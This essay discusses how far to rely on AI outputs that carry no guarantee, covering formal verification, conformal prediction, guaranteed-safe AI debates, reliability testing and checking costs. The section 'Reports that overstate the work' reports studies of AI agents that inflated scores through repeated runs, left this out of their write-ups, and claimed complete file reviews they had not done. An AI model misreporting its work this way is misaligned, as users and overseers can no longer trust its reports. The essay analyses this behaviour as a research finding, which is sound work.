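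AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind Signal, a messaging app. The proofs apply directly to the machine code, so they do not depend on a compiler being correct. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines and the program that checks the proofs. The proofs do not cover threats outside the software, such as someone reading a message on its owner's screen.

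### Conformal prediction

No proof can establish when the courier will arrive, because that depends on future events. Statistical methods can still guarantee a rate of success. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, describes one such method, conformal prediction, which works with any forecasting system, even a poor one.

Suppose the robot should give a range of arrival times that is right for 90% of deliveries.

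1. Fix the robot's forecasting rule and collect 999 deliveries that it did not learn from. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, calculate a score, here the number of minutes between the forecast and the actual arrival.
3. Put the scores in order and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 7 minutes.
4. For the next delivery, give a range from 7 minutes before the forecast to 7 minutes after it.

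The next delivery's score brings the total to 1,000. If each score is equally likely to be in any position when we sort them, the new one has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. In that case it is no larger than 7 minutes, and the range is right. In general, for n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate α, the method uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A worse forecasting rule has larger scores, so its range is wider, but the guarantee is the same.

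The calculation requires the 1,000 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent cases from a fixed source are exchangeable, and so are cards from a well-shuffled pack, although the cards are not independent. Like the learning bounds for finite evidence, the guarantee no longer holds if the lift breaks down after calibration. Unlike the first of those bounds, it does not require the learner's set of rules to contain the true rule.

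The 90% is also an average over all possible sets of calibration cases. A single set of 999 cases will usually give a long-run rate between 88% and 92%.

More importantly, an average rate promises nothing about a particular delivery. Suppose 90% of deliveries are during the day and the robot's ranges are right for 99% of them, but for only 9% of evening deliveries. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90,

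so the guarantee holds, although the range for an evening delivery is nearly always wrong. Calibrating evening deliveries separately would fix this particular problem, but someone has to think of it and collect the cases. No method can do the same for every possible circumstance without further assumptions. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Non-Parametric Regression* that if circumstances vary continuously, such a method would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

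One version of the method works even when the building changes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set the range more cautiously after each miss and less cautiously after each success. With a tolerated error rate and starting level of 10%, and an adjustment of 0.01 at each step, the share of misses over 10,000 deliveries is guaranteed to be within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. This holds whatever happens in the building, as long as the robot learns the actual arrival time after each delivery. But the guarantee is weak, because a robot could meet the same target by answering "at some time" for nine deliveries in ten and "never" for the tenth.

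### World models and provable safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proof to AI systems that act in the world. They argued that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so people should build machines that provably cannot cause certain harms. Advanced AI could find the proofs, and simple checkers that people trust could verify them. Hardware could block any program that lacks a proof.

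David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed this into a general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

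The certificate may also show that the probability of a violation is below some limit. Dalrymple designed a programme on this approach, to which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million.

For the courier, the specification might be that it has always stopped before it touches anyone. Suppose it drives at speed v, takes t seconds to react and slows down at rate a, while a person walks towards it at speed w. By the time it stops, the distance between them has shrunk by

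(v + w) × t + v²/(2a) + w × v/a.

With v = 1 metre per second, w = 2 metres per second, t = 0.2 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared, this comes to 1.85 metres. If the robot detects everyone within 2 metres, it can always stop in time. The proof does not depend on what the robot has learned, as long as a separate controller operates the brakes.

If a cleaner mops the floor, a falls to 0.5 and the distance becomes 5.6 metres, so the robot can hit someone. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a world model in which the floor was dry.

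In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued against provable safety on the grounds that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and nobody can prove that a model matches the physical world. Our models of systems as complicated as a body or a city are rough, and we cannot measure the starting conditions of such systems exactly. Dickson also pointed out that anyone can download a mathematical proof and check it, but to verify a claim about a machine, someone has to keep inspecting the machine.

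Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being exact. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the approach along these lines in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). For example, the courier's designer could assume that *a* might be as low as 0.5. The robot is then guaranteed to stop within 2 metres if it drives at no more than about 0.35 metres per second, roughly a third of its original speed. Engineers design bridges similarly, allowing for heavier loads than they expect.

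This is a good reply for hazards with a known worst case. The designer can measure braking on wet floors, and limits on walking speed are well known. The reply is weaker for harms that work through people's beliefs, biology or the economy, because nobody knows how to set a limit that is both safe and low enough to be useful. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that improves a drug by changing how two proteins bind. This may be harmless today, but a new germ that relies on a similar bond might appear later, and the system's world model cannot contain a germ that does not yet exist. The same work could then help someone make a weapon.

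The proofs about Signal show how far one part of the plan had progressed by late 2026. The rules for the processor are the world model, the security properties are the specification, and Lean is the verifier. AI can now produce proofs on a scale that was impossible when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. But processors are unusually easy to model because engineers build them to follow written rules. Better proof-writing does little to answer Dickson's objection, because the hard part is knowing whether the model is accurate.

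### Are general guarantees impossible?

Some recent papers argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a capable AI system in general. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes furthest and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible".

1. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task.
2. To teach a system a safety rule, they need examples that cover the whole rule.
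3. To produce those examples, they must already know everything the rule requires.
4. That is the knowledge they lacked in the first step, so they cannot make the system safe.

The argument fails because the second step leaves out other ways of enforcing a rule. For example, the separate controller that keeps the server room locked needs only one rule about one door, and no training examples.

Yao also argues that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a policy chosen at random has zero probability of being safe. That would not make safe policies hard to find, because developers don't choose policies at random, and members of a set with measure zero can be easy to find. Whole numbers, for example, have measure zero among all the numbers on a line but are easy to name.

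Yao's more substantial claim is that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. A single harmful input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a policy is safe. If so, no efficient method can check every policy unless P = NP. As with the travelling salesman problem, this applies to the worst case, and a designer can choose a system that is easier to check.

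Großmann makes a more careful argument from similar results. Verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, and for systems that can run any program it is undecidable. Großmann accepts that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But they cannot get a general guarantee for a system that may face any situation. Wang likewise denied that anyone can design an artificial general intelligence that is certain to be safe. Großmann's argument still leaves room for the cautious version of Dalrymple and colleagues' plan.

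Großmann adds that separate guarantees do not always combine. Suppose each courier robot is 70 centimetres wide and provably leaves at least 80 centimetres free when it stops in a corridor 160 centimetres wide. One robot leaves 90 centimetres free, but two side by side leave only 20, which is too narrow for anyone to get past in a fire. Both proofs are correct for a world model with one robot. An engineer could write a new proof for both robots together, but it would also have to cover anything else people leave in the corridor, such as a cleaner's trolley or a photocopier awaiting collection.

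## How far to rely on outputs that carry no guarantee

A doctor cannot prove that a diagnosis of appendicitis is right, and an engineer cannot list every effect of a new bridge. Both have limited knowledge and time, meet cases outside their training, and change with experience. The premises of the argument about AI systems therefore apply to people too. If they were a reason to distrust the courier robot, they would also be a reason to distrust every surgeon, so the argument may seem to justify too much distrust.

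Nobody can guarantee an AI system's answers, solutions or foresight. If that were reason enough to distrust the system, we would have to distrust surgeons too, since nobody can guarantee theirs. Patients trust surgeons because of evidence that they are reliable, such as examinations, supervised practice, records of past operations, and colleagues who would notice a run of bad results. Similar evidence can justify relying on an AI system, but AI systems differ from human professionals in ways that affect how much evidence we need.

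Copies of a model share its errors. If one doctor misremembers a dose, only that doctor's patients are at risk, but if a model has learned the wrong dose, every copy has learned it too. AI systems also work fast, so many errors can accumulate before anyone reviews their work. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who handles 50 requests a day makes one error a day, while a system that handles a million makes 20,000.

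AI systems can also fail in unfamiliar ways. Exams are informative about people partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones, however the page is laid out. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

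A person or company has to answer for a robot's mistakes, because a robot has no licence that can be taken away, as a surgeon's can be for ignoring the evidence. A robot's good record does not determine who should be responsible. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* therefore separates the moral justification for using machine learning from the justification for believing its outputs.

Engineers can test an AI system more thoroughly than anyone can test a surgeon. They can run the same version of the system through thousands of cases, including dangerous ones in simulation, and keep every output.

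### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) asked when researchers may believe the results of a computer simulation that has too many steps for any person to follow. They argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They called this view computational reliabilism and adapted it from Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

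This standard allows for errors. If the courier robot had a good record of telling people correctly where departments are, the visitor was justified in believing its answer of "fourth floor", even though the accounts department had moved.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations properly and whether its results match measurements
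- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models have in common
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Each source must itself be reliable, so a test of the courier is no more reliable than the floor plan used to mark its answers. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. The regress resembles the one that Hume's problem creates for inductive assumptions, and it is another reason this kind of justification falls short of a guarantee.

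*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms in general, using indicators of reliability that do not require seeing how the algorithm works inside. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, cautions that an artefact's reliability may depend on its internal features. For example, the language models that misbehaved when asked to reply as code had passed standard alignment tests, which did not reveal what the models had learned.

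Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, makes a different objection. If a doctor and an AI system disagree, computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on which patients we count. Suppose one patient in ten is a child. The system is right for 96.7% of adults and 80% of children, and the doctor is right for 93.3% of adults and 90% of children. The system is then more reliable overall (95% versus 93%), but the doctor is more reliable for children.

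In this example we can easily solve the problem by following the doctor for children and the system for adults. But every patient also belongs to many other groups, such as people with a certain disease or from a certain district, and comparing the doctor and the system within those groups may give different answers about which to follow. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison over all the others. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that an AI system can be reliable over a substantial local range of inputs and unreliable over all possible inputs, and argues for evaluating reliability over a restricted range. That suits a user who knows which inputs to expect, but a narrower range contains fewer past cases from which to estimate reliability.

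### When an output is worth checking

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong output, and c the cost of a check that catches every error in time. Acting without a check has an expected loss of p × L, so it makes sense to rely on the unchecked output if

p × L < c.

If 2% of outputs are wrong and each check costs $20, checking breaks even when L, the loss from an error, is $20/0.02, or $1,000. Checking every output saves money on average only if an error would cost more than that. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recommends essentially this rule for robots and other systems that use language models.

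A user can therefore be right to rely on the same robot for one task and not for another, even if its error rate is the same for both. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the courier decides or reports | Error rate | Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Expected loss without a check | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to take an ordinary letter | 2% | $40 | $20 | $0.80 | No |
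| Where to take a contract due today | 2% | $50,000 | $20 | $1,000 | Yes |
| How many minutes a round takes | 2% | $10 | Under $0.01 | $0.20 | Yes |

The last row shows why certificates are so useful. A computer can check an answer by adding up travel times or running a proof checker for a fraction of a cent, and at that price checking is worthwhile even when little is at stake.

Error rates also differ between tasks. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine-tenths of their questions like the first test and the rest like the second would get wrong answers about 12.7% of the time. A user with the reverse mix would get them about 41.2% of the time. If checking an answer costs $20, the break-even loss is about $158 for the first user and $49 for the second.

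A high general score is not enough reason to rely on a model either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Few checks catch every error. If an output is wrong with probability p and an error costs L, a check that catches a share d of errors prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. If the check costs c, the break-even loss rises from c/p for a perfect check to c/(p × d). When 2% of outputs are wrong, a $20 check that finds half the errors is worth its price only if an error costs more than $2,000. False alarms raise this figure because someone has to deal with them.

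The rule also depends on a good estimate of L. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the hundredth costs $1 million. The average loss is then $10,099 per error, so at a 2% error rate every output is worth the $20 check. But 500 outputs contain only about ten errors, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is a $1 million error. A user who averaged the losses so far would probably estimate L at $100 and stop checking. Samani and Atkeson warn that an average can hide large, rare errors in this way.

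### What a record without failures shows

The rule needs an error rate, and the obvious way to get one is to test the system. Suppose it completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

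For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 deliveries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the courier's failure rate is about 1%. The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound so that a robot with a failure rate above it would have had less than a 5% chance of making all 300 deliveries without a failure.

Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A courier that makes 100 deliveries a day would need 82 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

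Combining this bound with the reliance rule shows how much testing would justify leaving outputs unchecked. The bound 3/n must be no higher than c/L, so

n ≥ 3L/c.

If checking an output costs $20, a possible loss of $1,000 calls for 150 error-free trials, which are easy to arrange, while a possible loss of $20 million calls for three million. Testing alone can therefore justify relying on everyday outputs much more easily than on those that could cause a disaster, for which users also need checks, safeguards or proofs.

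The calculation also assumes that the trials are like the situations in which people will use the system. Zhao distinguishes tests designed to find faults, which use hard or suspicious cases, from tests designed to estimate reliability, which use each kind of case as often as it occurs in practice. A count of faults can be misleading because some faults almost never cause a failure. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

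Trials that are not independent provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If the courier's 2,000 test deliveries come in groups of 20 that always succeed or fail together, perhaps because each group uses the same lift on the same morning, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials. The bound then rises from 0.15% to 3%.

Restricting the range of cases, as Buijsman recommends, also has a drawback, because the record may contain hardly any evidence about a user's exact situation. Suppose the courier has made 3,000 deliveries without a failure, but only 30 of them were in the evening. The bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for deliveries in the same mix as before, but about 10% for evening deliveries alone.

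Finally, the record applies only until learning or an update changes the system. Hatherley notes that copies of a medical system updated separately at two hospitals can give different diagnoses for identical patients. Being up to date does not by itself make either diagnosis more likely to be right.

### Second opinions

If one system's error rate is still too high after testing, a second system might catch its mistakes. Suppose two systems are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. But if the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, they are both wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as many.

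Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. Choosing the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get independent answers.

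The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second is wrong when the first is. If each system is wrong in 5% of cases and both are wrong in 2.5%, then both are right in 92.5%. If they agree in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer in 1.5% of all cases. An answer they agree on is therefore wrong about 1.6% of the time, compared with 5% for one system alone. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, it would be wrong only about 0.09% of the time. Agreement is therefore still useful evidence, but far weaker than someone assuming independence would expect.

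Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In an older experiment described by Samani and Atkeson, GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks, of which 55 were valid. It approved 54 of the valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its approval raised the chance that a plan was valid only from 55% to 59%. A conventional program that applied the rules for moving blocks could reject every invalid plan.

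Errors can also be correlated across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of the models' agreement may be justified, since accurate models would also agree about who was unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model undervalues cannot rely on another employer's model to correct the mistake.

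### Stated confidence

A system could help its users by showing how likely each output is to be wrong. Its stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Calibration helps in applying the reliance rule only if confidence varies from answer to answer. Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time, an error costs $800 and a check costs $20. If the system always reports 98% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which outputs to check. Checking them all costs $20 per output, and checking none costs an average of $16 per output in errors. Now suppose the system reports 99.9% confidence for half its outputs and 96.1% for the other half, and is still perfectly calibrated. Checking only the second half reduces the average cost to $10.40 per output.

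The evidence on how well language models are calibrated is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In more recent results, four leading models answered too often even when the questions stated a penalty for errors, which is indirect evidence of overconfidence, and the selector calibrated on one set of trivia questions was much too confident on another. Calibration, like accuracy, therefore needs testing on the task at hand.

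### Reports that overstate the work

An agent that works for hours usually writes a report at the end, and its user has to decide how far to believe it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

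Both models reported better results than this, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method is useless. Their records show that both models recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them.

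The write-ups described the new methods in detail but left out that these did little or were based on existing work. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence for false statements could still have reached the wrong conclusion. This was one research task, so it does not show how often models mislead their users, but a larger study found a similar problem in simpler work.

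Tosato (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that it had left files unread. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

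Here the reliance rule leads to an easy check. A short program can compare the list of files with the record of which files the agent opened, so nobody has to rely on the agent's report. The record proves only that the agent opened a file, not that it understood the contents. Open-ended research takes more work to check because a person may have to repeat much of the analysis, which reduces the value of delegating it.

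### People as checkers

Often a person checks an output only by reading it. People can over-rely on AI, which means accepting its outputs when the evidence does not justify it. Zhao describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on three families of language models. Versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often than the originals, but they also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Participants who judged the answers missed some errors, particularly on difficult questions.

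This weakens human review where users most need it. A reader easily notices when a robot sends a parcel to a floor the building does not have, but may miss the error if the floor exists. The share of errors that reviewers catch may therefore be much lower for hard questions than overall. An organisation can measure this share by adding known errors to the outputs its staff review, though staff then spend part of their time on errors that were added for the test.

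Users also learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make those lessons wrong. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and an AI system fell sharply after an update and recovered only as people adjusted. Even an update that improves the system on average can have this effect if it introduces errors where users have stopped looking for them.

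Checking too much is also a mistake. If 2% of outputs are wrong and each error costs $100, someone who pays $20 to check an output avoids an expected loss of only $2.

### Acting with incomplete foresight

The reliance rule requires a figure for the loss from an error, but an action may have effects that nobody has thought of. People can still limit the damage by preferring steps they can reverse, starting with a small trial, and watching what happens.

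Suppose the courier robot takes boxes of old files to the shredder, and 2% of the boxes contain files that someone still needs. If losing one of those boxes costs $1,000, the expected loss is $20 per box. Storing each box for a month before shredding it costs $1. If the owners reclaim 90% of the boxes they need within that month, the expected loss falls to $2 per box, and the total cost to $3. This works as long as the owners notice in time that a box is missing, even if they did not foresee why they might need it.

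Reversibility also has limits. Storage takes up space and delays the work, and it does not help with a box whose owner is away until the following month. Some actions have no reversible version. Foster notes that AI agents often have effects that are difficult or impossible to undo. For example, a courier that reads a confidential letter aloud cannot make people forget it. Knowing which actions are reversible also takes foresight. Leaving a box beside the glass door looked easy to undo because the robot could come back and move it, but moving the box would not have repaired the glass.

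A limited trial reduces how much can go wrong at once. If a new version of the courier's software has an unknown fault, trying it on one robot out of fifty causes about a fiftieth of the errors that installing it on all of them would. But the other 49 robots go without any improvements until the trial ends. Even a month of 3,000 deliveries without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 1,000, and the trial may not include the circumstances that trigger the fault.

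Samani and Atkeson suggest widening the range of actions open to a system after a run of successes and narrowing it after a run of failures. Something other than the model must enforce the range, such as the separate controller that operates the courier's locks. Samani and Atkeson make an exception for actions excluded for safety, where the evidence should come from simulations or tests outside normal operation. For example, operators should test the robot with the fire doors in one of these ways before letting it use them in normal operation.

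A robot can also ask for help. Samani and Atkeson describe a planner called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to produce a set of actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user. With a higher target probability, the robot asks more questions, and users who have to answer too many may stop reading them carefully.

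Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of outputs even after a system has earned some trust, because a user who stops checking will not notice if the system gets worse. If each check costs $20, checking one output in twenty costs an average of $1 per output. Suppose the robot courier makes 100 deliveries a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 10%. Over ten days, the sample would contain about five errors instead of one, which is enough to raise suspicion. By then the courier would have made about 80 more errors than usual, most of them outside the sample.

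Checking a sample also finds only the kinds of effects that people look for. Someone who checks whether each parcel reached the right desk won't find out about the cleaner's trolley and the cracked door unless the cleaner can report the accident and someone connects it with the box.
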